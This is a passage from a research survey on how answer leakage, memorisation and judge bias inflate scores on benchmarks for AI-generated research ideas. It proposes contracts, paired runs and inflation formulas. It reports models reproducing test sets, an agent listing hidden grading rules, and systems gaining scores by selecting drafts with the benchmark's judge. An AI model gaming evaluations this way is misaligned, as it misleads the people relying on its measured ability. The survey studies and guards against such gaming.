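Equal access does not make *g*₁ and *g*₂ zero, or even equal. Suppose a leaky topic adds 0.2 points to the score of a system that reads it once and 0.6 to the score of a system whose agents reread it every round. The second system gains 0.4 points on the first, though both followed the contract. EIG also returns to its input this way, but nobody has measured whether that increases its score inflation.

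EIG also leads by 0.31 points on LiveIdeaBench, where items have no target paper to leak. This is some evidence that its advantage does not come entirely from leakage. Its lead on AI Idea Bench is larger, at 0.59, but the two scores measure different things, so the difference between the leads is not an estimate of how much leakage inflates scores.

### A common reading list or each system's own tools

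Giving every system the same inputs can put a system built around search at a disadvantage. Some evaluations accept this to compare how well systems reason from the same material, while others let each system work much as its designers intended.

#### The case for a closed context

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, gave every system the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references and allowed no search. They removed the search tools and prebuilt databases from five research agents, ran each agent on two base models, and compared the agents with 14 language models working alone. 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of proposals.

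One of the agents, AI-Researcher (not the system of that name in EIG's comparison), raised the overall rating of DeepSeek V3.2 from 1,099.5 to 1,276.5. On the standard Elo scale, a 177-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The other four agents scored lower than DeepSeek V3.2 alone.

AI-Researcher's gain can't be explained by a better library or a lucky search, because every system had the same text. Limiting systems to supplied text also makes leaks easier to find, since the benchmark's builder has only one set of documents to check for each item.

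But Chen and colleagues did not equalise the token budget. AI-Researcher used about 99,000 tokens per task, compared with 15,000 for DeepSeek V3.2 alone. The extra tokens may have contributed to AI-Researcher's gain, although they don't guarantee a high rating, since another agent, ResearchAgent, used 119,000 and did worse than the base model. Proposal length also varied, and between systems with similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time.

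The greater drawback of this design is that it removes parts some agents rely on. ResearchAgent normally expands from a core paper and looks up related concepts. MOOSE-Chem was designed for chemistry, but it had to work without its chemistry corpus and propose ideas in computer science. Its low rating is therefore weak evidence of how useful the complete system would be to a chemist. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of agents covers only the components they kept.

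#### The case for native workflows

The main comparison in *InsightPro* preserves more of how each system usually works. All systems use the same base model and research field, and each delivers five ideas per field, but their access to literature differs.

| System | Literature available |
|---|---|
| Most rival systems | Local search of a fixed collection of 283,008 paper records, with the internet blocked |
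| Chain of Ideas | Live search of arXiv and the scholarly index OpenAlex, with no date cutoff |
| IdeaScientist | Its own library and full texts from arXiv when run with GPT-6 Astra; the fixed collection with other models |
| AI Scientist v3 | Five preselected papers, mostly as abstracts, and no search |
| InsightPro | Its own database, condensed from 256,227 papers |

This kind of comparison is more relevant to a researcher choosing a tool, because it lets InsightPro use its database, the main thing its designers built. The comparison has no target papers, so a search without a date cutoff cannot return the answer, though it can give a system more recent work to build on.

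InsightPro's multi-agent version led every rival on contribution, importance and novelty when the team averaged the two judges' scores, but it drafted 30 ideas per field and selected five. Some rivals also choose among drafts, and CycleResearcher writes ten papers for every one it delivers. The team acknowledges that the results do not separate the benefits of better-organised knowledge from those of a larger budget for generating and selecting ideas.

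A comparison with ordinary retrieval comes closer to isolating the database's effect. The team tested a simpler system that retrieved papers from the same sources but didn't have the condensed findings. Averaged over four base models and both judges, it scored 2.61 for contribution, compared with 3.03 for InsightPro's multi-agent version. But the simpler system also skipped InsightPro's longer process of drafting and discussion, and wrote a single idea from the papers it retrieved.

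*InsightPro*'s other test measures how closely systems can recover later papers. Leakage is a concern here because the target papers came from the same broad resource that InsightPro's database is built on. Each system could submit up to ten ideas, with no limit on cost. On a scale of 0 to 3, InsightPro's multi-agent version averaged 0.84 and the best rival averaged 0.63.

The team limited the supplied literature to material that predates each target. This is harder with a condensed database than with a list of papers, because one entry can merge findings from several years. Deleting a later paper from an entry's list of sources would not remove that paper's influence on the wording. Rebuilding each entry from earlier papers alone would avoid this problem, but the team does not explain how it handled merged entries.

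#### Why both results are useful

Suppose system A has no search tool and system B relies on one. The table gives invented scores for target recovery.

| System | Common text only | Own tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35 |
| B | 30 | 45 |

A leads by 5 points when both systems use the same text, and B leads by 10 when each uses its own tools. The first result matters more for studying how models reason, and the second for choosing a research assistant. Comparing the two results also shows that B's tools add 15 points. B's search logs can then help in checking whether some of those points came from finding the target.

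A third test could let each system use its own search method on the same frozen collection, much as most of InsightPro's rivals did. If B scored 42 in this test, its search method would account for 12 of the 15 points, and documents outside the collection for the other 3. If B scored 32, most of the gain would depend on outside documents, which would be the first place to look for a leak.

When a benchmark tests ideas through experiments, it can also use the same later steps for every system. Yu and colleagues gave ideas from CAR and a competing system, AI Scientist-v2, to the same program for writing and running code. On eight machine learning tasks, CAR won 75.0% of its pairwise comparisons with all the other systems, and AI Scientist-v2 won 56.2% of its own. The shared program makes it less likely that better coding explains the difference, but it did not guarantee that every idea was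 tested as proposed. On one task, Yu and colleagues could not find CAR's proposed mechanism in the saved code.

### Instructions and enforcement

A builder can ask a model not to use certain information, or can make that information unavailable. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) do both in *PaperOrchestra*. Their system writes complete papers from a summary of an idea and a record of experiments. To test it, they reconstructed these inputs from 200 published conference papers.

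PaperOrchestra removed authors, titles, citations and web addresses from these materials. Its literature search discards any paper dated after the cutoff or without a verified database record. Because these rules control only what the system receives, PaperOrchestra also gave every writing system the same anti-leakage prompt to guard against memorised papers. The prompt does not remove those papers from the model's weights, and a model can still draw on them without leaving any sign in its answer.

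Using the same prompt for every system is fair, but systems may still differ in how much they rely on memory. Equal treatment can also involve giving every system more of the target paper. Song and colleagues gave all systems the original papers' figures because some competing systems could not draw diagrams. That is reasonable in a test of writing, where the research is already finished, but in an idea benchmark, a diagram of the target paper's method would reveal the answer to every system.

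*Ideation Arena* also combines enforcement with instruction, by removing the search tools and telling models to draw only on the supplied references. Taken literally, the instruction also forbids the general knowledge any researcher would use. A model can't follow it completely, and a model that follows it only in part might leave out useful background while still reproducing an idea from memory.

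Chen and colleagues checked whether higher-rated systems wrote proposals closer to the source papers and found almost no relationship (correlation −0.04). Memory of the source papers is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but the similarity measure was coarse. Average similarity was 0.935 between a proposal and its source paper, and 0.933 between two systems' proposals for the same task. The measure could easily miss one crucial idea from the source paper in an otherwise ordinary proposal.

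### A contract for one item

The contract below is for the invented flood paper, whose method gives more weight to rivers in the training data that resemble the river of interest. Suppose the paper first became public on March 14, 2026. All model calls pass through a gateway, a program that records each request and can block it.

| Item | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fields | An item number and this text: "Flood models work well on rivers where gauges have recorded water levels for decades. Most rivers have no gauge. Propose a way to forecast floods on them." | Compare the files each system can open with this list |
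| Hidden fields | Everything else in the record, including the target's title, references, method summary and grading criteria | Replace each hidden field with a unique random string and search every prompt for those strings |
| Documents | A frozen collection of 4,000 papers on flooding and machine learning, in versions public before December 14, 2025 | Compare the hash of every returned text with the hash in the frozen list |
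| Tools | One search tool for this collection, up to 40 searches, no internet | Try to open an outside web page from each system's environment, and check that the gateway rejects requests for web search |
| Base model | The same version and settings for every system, with training data ending in January 2026 | Read the model version and settings from the gateway's records |
| Training | The visible fields of 300 development items, offered to every team | Compare development and test targets by identifier, title and similarity of abstract |
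| Budget | 60,000 tokens, covering everything that any model reads or writes, including rejected drafts and critics' comments | Count tokens at the gateway |
| Proposal | One proposal of 300 to 400 words, with sections on the problem, the method and how to test it | Count proposals and words before judging |
| Failures | One rerun after a hardware or network fault; any other missing or invalid proposal scores zero | Check that every system has a score for every item |

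This contract suits a comparison in which all systems use the same documents. For a native comparison, the builder would change the rules on documents and tools, keep the other rules, and record everything each system reads.

Suppose one system's code gives the main agent only the permitted text but passes the whole record to a planning agent. The final proposal may look normal, especially if the planner ignores most of the record, but searching the planner's prompt for the random strings will still reveal the breach.

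The strings can disappear if another program summarises the record first. To catch leaks in that case, the builder can run the system twice with different hidden text, using a stand-in for the language model that always gives the same replies. If the system has no other source of randomness, any difference between the two runs' prompts means that hidden text has influenced them.

A critic that checks novelty may be able to search the web even when the benchmark's computers block internet access, because some companies that host language models run web search on their own servers. The gateway therefore has to reject any request that turns this search on.

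The contract should also state what happens after a breach. If one system's code exposed a hidden field, the builder should discard all of that system's results, fix the code and rerun every item, since the same code handled them all. If the shared text or collection contained the answer, the builder should repair or remove the item for every system.

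## Keeping the scoring text from generators, training and judges

The checks in the flood contract look for hidden text in prompts, but scoring text can also shape proposals without appearing in any prompt. Suppose a developer notices that a system keeps missing the target's idea on the flood item and adds one line to the system's instructions for every item: "Consider whether all training data should count equally." This line gives away the answer, but a search for the random strings would not detect it.

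Scoring text can escape in at least five such ways.

| Route | Safeguard | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset keeps answers in the same file as inputs | Store the answers where only the judge's program can read them | The generating program crashes when the answer file is missing |
| A search tool finds a public copy of the answers | Block the benchmark's own pages and keep some items private | Search logs contain the benchmark's name or passages from its answers |
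| Training rewards a model for meeting the criteria of test papers | Use different papers, criteria and judges for training and testing | The training reward rises but scores on new papers do not |
| A system picks its best draft with the benchmark's own judge | Score the chosen draft with another judge or with human experts | The system's lead shrinks under the new judge |
| Developers adjust prompts after seeing test results | Tune on a development set and save the test set for the end | Scores fall on items the developers have not seen |

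### Answer files and public copies

A program that loads a whole record can accidentally pass on the answer, and the mistake is harder to notice when the answer looks like a proposal. The references that Liu and colleagues wrote for *MindFlow* have the same format as its proposals, so a reference included in a prompt by mistake could look like an ordinary sample answer.

Keeping the inputs and answers in separate files prevents most of these accidents. The input file is stored on the generator's computer and the answer file on the judge's, with only an item number to link them. That number should be random, because a preprint identifier could be used to look up the target paper.

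Storing the answers in a separate file doesn't protect them if they are also on the web. Benchmark builders publish their data so that others can repeat their experiments, and they print worked examples in their papers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the paper behind ResearchPlanGen, comes with the full dataset of research goals, criteria and reference solutions, and its appendix shows graded examples. The AI Idea Bench paper prints the hidden motivation for MuseChat, so a system that searches for conversational music recommendation could find that motivation without finding the target paper.

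*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a blocklist. In this benchmark, a system receives a research idea and writes a full plan, so the hidden text is the published paper's plan and a set of yes-or-no questions about it. In small trials, search engines could find the published paper from the idea alone, so the blocklist excludes that paper, every paper that cites it, and everything published after January 30, 2025, the submission deadline of the conference that accepted the benchmark's source papers.

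A benchmark paper that prints an item will normally cite the item's target paper, so blocking the papers that cite the target usually blocks the benchmark paper too. It would not block a dataset page with no reference list. This gap matters little in Idea2Plan, where the search covers only arXiv, but a system with access to the open web also needs to block the benchmark's repository, project page and copies.

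### Rewards computed from the answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Even if the model never reads the grading criteria, it still learns about them from the scores. With ten yes-or-no criteria, the total can take eleven values, so one score conveys at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. The scores from hundreds of attempts at the same paper can convey far more.

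Wang and colleagues use PaperGym's criteria in two ways during training. A copy of the model that can see the criteria teaches the student, which is then rewarded using the same criteria. This is a reasonable way to train a model, as long as it is tested on different papers.

Training data can easily overlap with a benchmark's targets by accident when one group trains a model and another tests it. ResearchPlanGen's machine learning section has 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper at NeurIPS 2023, NeurIPS 2024 or ICLR 2025. AI Idea Bench takes some of its targets from the most highly rated papers at NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. A model trained on ResearchPlanGen may therefore have been rewarded for planning the same research it must later propose in AI Idea Bench. Another 6,573 training goals come from 2024 arXiv papers, which could include AI Idea Bench targets from other conferences.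 The extent of the overlap is unknown, but comparing titles would reveal it.

Some teams separate training papers from test papers by date. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 19,670 pairs of ideas, one better and one worse, to train a model that scores research ideas. The published papers behind the training pairs are older than those in their benchmark, and none appears in both. Huang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 2,000 plans from ICML 2024 and tested them on papers from ICML 2025. The trained models did worse than the originals and invented more material, especially about earlier literature, so there was no gain that leakage could explain.

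Training and test data drawn from separate papers can still share a cue that gives away the answer. One version of IdeaReward agreed with human experts on all 50 pairs that compared a human idea with a machine idea, but on only 67.3% of pairs of conference submissions. Its training data also included human–machine pairs, so it may have partly learned to tell whether a human or a machine wrote an idea. However, Xin and colleagues tested for simple shortcuts and concluded that these do not explain its performance.

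A model can also learn what a particular judge rewards, such as long lists of experiments. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) therefore uses separate scorers, as well as separate papers, for training and evaluation. For training, GPT-5.4 writes three to seven requirements and up to four disqualifiers for each topic, using later papers as good examples and earlier papers as bad ones. The final evaluation uses different criteria and finds matching papers with a different search index. An optional procedure rewrites the training criteria as the model improves and keeps every version, so that the team can check whether a higher reward comes with better results on held-out topics.

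MindFlow's reward comes from an LLM judge and does not depend on the answers. The judge compares the system's own ideas with each other on six dimensions, and a controller learns which ways of thinking tend to win. The final evaluation also relies on LLM judges and six dimensions, so the controller could have learned what raises such judges' scores. A study with six human experts makes this a less likely explanation for MindFlow's success. MindFlow led VirSci, the next-best system, by 0.071 under the LLM judges (0.541 to 0.470) and by 0.105 under the experts (0.580 to 0.475).

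### Choosing drafts and prompts with the scorer

A system often writes several drafts and submits the best. If the benchmark's judge makes the choice with the scoring text in view, the choice itself leaks the answer. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of matching the target, independently of the others. A system that submits one draft at random will match 10% of targets. If it writes seven drafts and the judge picks the closest one, it will match

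1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

The system is no better at having ideas, and the model that wrote the drafts never saw an answer.

A judge without an answer key can't leak the scoring text in this way, but using the same judge to select and score drafts still inflates the result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of seven drafts' scores will be about 1.35 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the chosen draft's true quality will be only about 0.68 standard deviations above the average. The rest of the apparent gain comes from the judge's errors in that draft's favour, which another judge would be less likely to repeat.

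When Xin and colleagues tested how well IdeaReward selects ideas, two human experts who had no part in the selection compared the picks, so IdeaReward could not gain from grading its own choices. For each of 60 topics, IdeaReward and three other models each picked one of seven ideas. Excluding ties, the experts preferred IdeaReward's pick to a general-purpose scoring model's in 81.6% of cases, to GLM-5.2's in 68.8% and to GPT-5.5's in 63.3%, though the last result was not statistically significant.

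Developers also make selections when they try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 200 items, and each prompt has a true match rate of 20%. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 5 points above its true rate. The effect would usually be smaller in practice because prompts tested on the same items tend to succeed and fail together.

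Huang and colleagues set aside 30 papers for development and kept 200 for the final evaluation. They used plans for five of the development papers to choose their judge. Benchmark builders can keep development and test papers separate in their own work, but they can't make other teams do the same once the test answers are public. A scoring server that accepts only a few submissions per team offers better protection.

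### Cutoff dates and ageing benchmarks

Recall becomes possible when the target paper, or a text that describes its idea, was public before the model's training ended.

To rule out recall, a builder has to check that the target first became public after the newest text in the model's training data was written. Developers often report a cutoff only for pretraining, the main stage of learning from large amounts of text, but later stages may use newer text. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't update the model under the same name. ResearchPlanGen's arXiv test set meets this standard because its papers date from August and September 2025, after the release of the models in the study.

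*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* uses medical papers that go back to March 2023, so some models may have seen them in pretraining. It argues that an improvement after training would still show the value of the method. That is mostly fair, since anything the model had memorized was already there before this training. But the training might also teach a model to make better use of what it had memorized.

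Huang and colleagues drew Idea2Plan's 200 test papers from the spotlight and oral papers of ICML 2025. They excluded any paper with an arXiv version from before October 2024, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. This filter can miss papers that appeared early somewhere other than arXiv. ICLR, for example, publishes the papers it rejects, and their authors often submit them elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out partial memorisation from overlapping text.

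A clean benchmark becomes more prone to leakage as newer models' training data extends past its cutoff, which Qiu and colleagues set at October 2023 for AI Idea Bench. The table compares AI Idea Bench and Idea2Plan with training cutoffs that model developers have reported. The last two columns are estimates based on the conferences' dates.

| Model | Reported cutoff | AI Idea Bench targets already public | Idea2Plan targets already public |
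|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | October 2023 | None known | None known |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | Many | None known |
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | Most | None known |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | Nearly all | Probably some |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | All | All |

The answer key can also end up in the training data of later models. AI Idea Bench came out in April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on both the target paper and the benchmark's summary of its motivation and method. The model could then reproduce the exact points that the judge is told to check.

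Replacing the papers regularly keeps a benchmark useful. Xin and colleagues plan to update theirs every six months. But the new papers may be easier or harder to match, so a higher score on a new edition does not necessarily mean that models have improved. Running a few older models on each edition would help to distinguish better models from easier papers.

### What models remember

Recent models can reproduce large parts of some public test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to act as assistants. Its 20 benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics, coding and science, and include MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, but none tests research ideas.

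The study gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with any options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems and 80.1% of GSM8K's mathematics problems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%.

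| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is severe, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. It can also miss memorized solutions, because it requires an exact match. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval with its own reference solutions, although it had clearly memorized the original problems. A test for exact wording would be even less reliable for research ideas, which a model can easily reword.

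The same study looked for hidden grading rules in the work of AI agents. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the older Kimi K3.

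An idea benchmark could use a similar test by showing a model only the visible input and asking for the grading criteria. A capable model will guess some of them correctly, so the builder would need to compare the results with results on new items the model can't have seen.

### Do newer models recall more ideas?

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models trained before and after the reference papers appeared. For each of four areas of AI research, they froze a collection of literature at the end of 2025. LLM agents searched the collection and wrote 300 proposals for each combination of model, area and method. The study then compared these proposals with the papers published in the same area from January to August 2026.

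Citation matching measures how closely the proposals' references resemble those of the new papers. For idea matching, a judge checks whether a proposal and a paper agree on the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement earn more credit. The human level is the level of agreement among the 2026 papers themselves.

Two models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in 2025, so their training data can't include the reference papers. Four others came out between July and September 2026, and their training data might include some of those papers.

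| Models | Citation matching, share of human level | Idea matching, share of human level |
|---|---|---|
| Two from 2025 | 22% | 26% |
| Four from 2026 | 28% | 14% |

The newer models did worse on ideas, whereas they should have done better if recall helped. They did somewhat better on citations, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to greater capability. The researchers conclude that the benchmark does not depend on memorisation and that including the newer models does not change its main findings.

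The comparison can rule out a large benefit from recall more easily than a small one, because the models differ in many other ways. Much of the older group's lead on ideas comes from Llama 4 Scout. When agents could read each other's earlier proposals, its idea matching averaged 4.23% across the four areas, compared with 2.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.58% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models. Human reviewers gave Llama 4 Scout the lowest ratings, so it may have matched many papers by writing in general terms.

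Zhong and colleagues also scored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a reported cutoff of March 2026, separately on papers from before and after the end of that month. Its raw idea-matching scores were higher for the earlier papers in 13 of 16 comparisons, but those papers also matched each other more closely in three of the four areas. After adjustment for this similarity, the model scored higher on the earlier papers in only nine of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

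This is good evidence that recall had little effect in IdeaTaste, but it may not apply to AI Idea Bench. Papers from the last three months before a model's cutoff have had little time to gather citations, summaries and discussion, so its training data will contain few descriptions of them. Many of AI Idea Bench's targets had been public for two years by March 2026. IdeaTaste's agents also receive only a broad area or topic, while a topic such as the one AI Idea Bench gives for MuseChat is nearly the paper's title and could easily prompt a model to recall the paper.

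Mo and colleagues tested for recall more directly in AgentIdeaBench by asking 21 models to recite each target paper's background and reference list. The recited backgrounds barely overlapped with the real text, averaging 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that could reproduce more of a target also scored slightly lower on the benchmark (correlation −0.32), although with 21 models this could be due to chance. Mo and colleagues conclude that memorisation gives no measurable advantage, but most of their models predate the targets, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on them.

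Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid recall in *DeepResearch Arena* by using language models to create research tasks from recordings of more than 200 academic seminars, which they argue rarely end up in training data. They checked for leaks by giving a model the first half of a task and comparing its continuation with the second half.

This check can detect a memorised task description, but a language model had only just written those descriptions. A tested model could fail to complete the sentence and still have learned about the underlying research in training, especially if the speaker had already published the work. Asking the model about the seminar's main idea would be a better test.

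### Judges that know the answer

In target recovery, the judge needs the scoring text, so the builder should keep it from spreading beyond the judge. The judge should return only a score until the system has submitted its final proposal, because a comment such as "does not give more weight to similar rivers" would reveal the answer to a system that revises its drafts. If another company hosts the judge, the builder should also check whether that company trains on customers' requests, since every grading request contains an answer.

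In open-ended grading, the judge receives no scoring text but may have memorized the paper an idea came from. Mo and colleagues encountered this problem while calibrating AgentIdeaBench's judge. They rewrote the hypotheses of highly cited landmark papers in the benchmark's format and had an early version of the judge score them from 1 to 10. The landmark ideas averaged 4.78, below the 5.20 average for the models' ideas, and none scored above 6.5.

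Mo and colleagues' explanation is that the judge recognised the landmark ideas as already known and gave them about 5 for originality. Models' ideas that fluently recombined existing work, with no precedent that the judge could find, received about 8. Under the weights in the final benchmark, three points of originality change the total by

3 × 2 / 5.5 ≈ 1.1 points.

The landmark ideas trailed by only 0.42 points, so a penalty of this size would be enough to reverse the order. Recognition was probably not the only cause, since the judge also gave higher scores to dense technical detail, which models produce easily.

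After seven rounds of changes, the judge receives earlier papers from a date-limited search and is told to base its originality score on them, without overruling them from memory. Mo and colleagues also changed how it scores detail, feasibility and impact. Seven ideas from recent award-winning papers then averaged 7.71, above every model's average.

The change from 4.78 to 7.71 overstates the effect of the new rules, because the two figures are scores for different sets of papers. The award-winning papers were newer, so the judge may have been less familiar with them, and Mo and colleagues had rewritten them to state explicitly what was new. The revised judge also separates award-winning ideas from models' ideas much better in some fields than in others. The gap in originality scores was 2.14 points in computer science but 0.28 in biology. Mo and colleagues consider the scores most reliable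 in computer science and physics.

Judges can also fail to recognise published work. Xin and colleagues took 50 ideas from arXiv papers released between January and October 2025, removed identifying details and gave the ideas to four automated evaluators. One was GPT-5.5, which had no search tool but had training data extending to December 2025. The other three could look up earlier work, and the researchers deliberately allowed them to find the source papers.

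The evaluators wrongly rated between 42% and 100% of the published ideas as novel. Two systems with web search, InnoEval and ARIS, found the source paper for only 14% and 48% of ideas, respectively. Intern-Atlas, which searches a network of linked papers, found it for 80% but still rated every idea as novel. An evaluator therefore needs to use the source paper in its score as well as find it.

The two studies may seem to disagree because their papers were not equally well known. Mo and colleagues used landmark papers that a judge would almost certainly recognize, while Xin and colleagues included papers with few citations. However, more citations reduced the error rate for only one of the four evaluators, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

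### Comparing human and machine ideas

These errors can distort a comparison between human and machine ideas because the human ideas usually come from published papers. If a judge recognises them, it may score them lower for originality, or higher for feasibility because they are known to have worked. Neither effect applies to a new machine idea. If a machine copies a little-known paper, the judge may miss the copying and give the idea full marks for novelty. The result can therefore depend partly on which human papers are chosen.

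MindFlow's evaluation is open to this problem because LLM judges compare its ideas with published target papers, which they may recognise. On novelty, they preferred MindFlow's motivation 74.4% of the time but its method only 36.1% of the time. If the judges had marked down every idea they recognised, they should have marked down the published methods too, so recognition can't explain the whole pattern. It may still have affected individual comparisons.

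Human reviewers can have unfair knowledge too. In IdeaTaste's blind review, eleven researchers scored papers from 2026 and machine proposals on a scale of 0 to 100. They rated the papers 20 points higher for expected success but only 4 points higher for presentation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals' main weakness is execution. But the reviewers read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal's can only predict that it will. This may explain some of the gap in expected success.

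A fairer comparison would use human ideas first made public after the judge's training ended, with all results removed before grading. IdeaTaste already has suitable summaries, which describe each paper's problem, approach and research plan but leave out its findings. Researchers should also ask the judge or reviewer, after each idea is scored, whether they recognise it, and then check whether the ranking changes without the recognised ideas.

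## Measuring how much leakage raises scores and changes rankings

Checks of fields, prompts and search logs can show that part of an answer reached a system. The benchmark's builder then has to decide whether the scores are still worth reporting, which depends on how much the leak raised them and whether it changed the ranking.

### From a leakage rate to inflation

A leakage rate, such as the share of criteria that a reader can infer from the task description, does not measure how much leakage raises scores, because a system may overlook the leaked criteria or might have met them anyway.

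Suppose a judge grades proposals against yes-or-no criteria, and a share *L* of the criteria leaks. A system meets the leaked criteria at a rate *p* and the rest at a rate *q*, so its score is

*Lp* + (1 − *L*)*q*.

If the leaked criteria would otherwise be as hard as the rest, the system would score *q* without the leak. The inflation is then

*L*(*p* − *q*).

For ResearchPlanGen-ML, Wang and colleagues measured a leakage rate of about 0.313. At that rate, a system with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.30 scores 0.488, of which 0.188 is inflation. At the 0.037 rate for PaperGym's training set, the same system scores 0.322, of which 0.022 is inflation. A system that does no better on leaked criteria than on the others has no inflation at either rate.

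The assumption of equal difficulty will often be wrong. Let *r* be the rate at which the system would meet the leaked criteria without the leak. The inflation is then *L*(*p* − *r*). Some leaked criteria are easy to meet anyway, such as "compares the method with existing ones". If *r* is 0.6, the inflation in the first example falls from 0.188 to 0.094. If the leaked criteria instead cover the most surprising parts of the paper, *r* might be 0.1 and the inflation 0.250. Measuring *r* takes an experiment, because it can't be calculated from an ordinary run of the benchmark.

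Published scores limit how much the leak could have added. GPT-5.1 scored 61.7 out of 100 on ResearchPlanGen-ML in Wang and colleagues' tests. If that is the share of criteria it met, *q* can't be below 0.442, because *p* can't exceed 1. Assuming the criteria are equally difficult, the leak added at most about 17 points. Qwen3-1.7B scored 4.9, so the same leak can't have added more than 4.9 points to its score. Claude Sonnet 5 was only 1.6 points behind GPT-5.1, and we can't tell from these scores which of the two would lead on clean criteria.

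### How a leak changes the order

Suppose system A is the one from the first example, and system B meets fewer of the leaked criteria but more of the others.

| System | Leaked criteria met | Other criteria met | Score at *L* = 0.313 | Score at *L* = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.488 | 0.322 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.431 | 0.404 |

B is better when it has to work out the answer, but A leads by 0.057 at the higher leakage rate. A might be a system that carefully repeats every detail of its prompt, and B one that departs from the prompt to try something else. In general, A overtakes B when

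*L*(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) > (1 − *L*)(*q*ᵦ − *q*ₐ),

where the subscripts *a* and *β* stand for systems A and B. With the rates in the table, this happens once *L* exceeds 0.2.

A leak can also hide a real difference between two systems without reversing their order. If both meet the leaked criteria equally often, the gap between their scores shrinks to (1 − *L*) times the gap on clean criteria. A gap of 0.10 on clean criteria would shrink to 0.069 at *L* = 0.313, and to 0.01 if nine in ten criteria leaked.

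### Four ways to measure the effect

Four designs can help to estimate inflation. They appear here roughly in order of strength.

#### Paired runs

The most direct test is to run the same system on the same items with and without the suspect text. In the flood item, the suspect text is the diagnosis that current models treat all rivers alike. The table shows three versions of one sentence in the task description, and everything else stays the same.

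| Version | Sentence in the flood problem |
|---|---|
| With the suspect text | Existing models treat every river in the training data as equally informative. |
| Without it | Existing models learn from rivers where gauges have recorded water levels. |
| Swapped from another item | Existing models ignore how traffic changes over the life of a bridge. |

A paired run compares the first two versions. The replacement sentence repeats information the system already has, so the description keeps its length and form. The builder uses the same model, literature, budget and judge for both versions, and doesn't tell the judge which version produced a proposal. Each version needs several proposals because a model's answers vary from run to run. The average difference in score per item then estimates the inflation without assuming anything about *r*.

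This works only if the edit removes the leak and leaves the problem intact. Cutting the description down to "flood forecasting" would also lower the score, but mostly because the system could then answer a different question.

Removing overlapping leaks one at a time can underestimate their effect. If both the description and the reading list point to weighting by similarity, removing only one may not change scores. The builder should also test a version with both removed.

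It helps to run a few items with the normally hidden method summary visible. If even that barely raises the score, the judge can't recognise the answer, so a small effect from the suspect text would be weak evidence that the text leaks little.

#### A paraphrase-only control

A builder can also write a simple program that rewords the visible input as a proposal without adding any ideas. The program's score shows how much credit the benchmark gives for restating the task. On AI Idea Bench, such a program should get nearly full marks for topic matching. The builder would need to compare its multiple-choice score with the guessing level, about 0.44 for two ideas, rather than with zero.

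This control takes little work, because one set of paraphrases can be used for every system in the comparison. But its score doesn't show how much the leak inflated any real system's score, since that system might have earned some of the same marks without the leak. The control can also miss a strong hint. For example, rewording the complaint about equally informative rivers doesn't produce the remedy, though a capable system would infer the remedy from the complaint immediately.

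#### Swapped inputs

In a swap, the system receives the suspect text from another item, as in the last row of the table. If it scores as well with the swapped text as with the original, the content of the original text contributed little to the score.

However, swapped text can also lower a score by misleading the system. Suppose a system scores 0.49 with the true text, 0.30 with neutral text and 0.22 with swapped text. Of the 0.27 difference between true and swapped text, 0.08 comes from misleading the system, which is the drop from neutral to swapped text. Swapping text between closely related items should reduce this problem.

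*Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind. GPT-4 gave hypotheses generated from the true background and inspirations an average of 3.876 for validity, and those generated from randomly chosen ones 3.773. The gaps were 0.043 for novelty and 0.163 for helpfulness. The ratings did not measure closeness to the published hypotheses, so these small gaps don't show that the true inputs leaked little about them. GPT-4 even rated the published hypotheses lower for validity, at 3.700 on average, than the ones generated from random inputs.

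#### Removing flagged items

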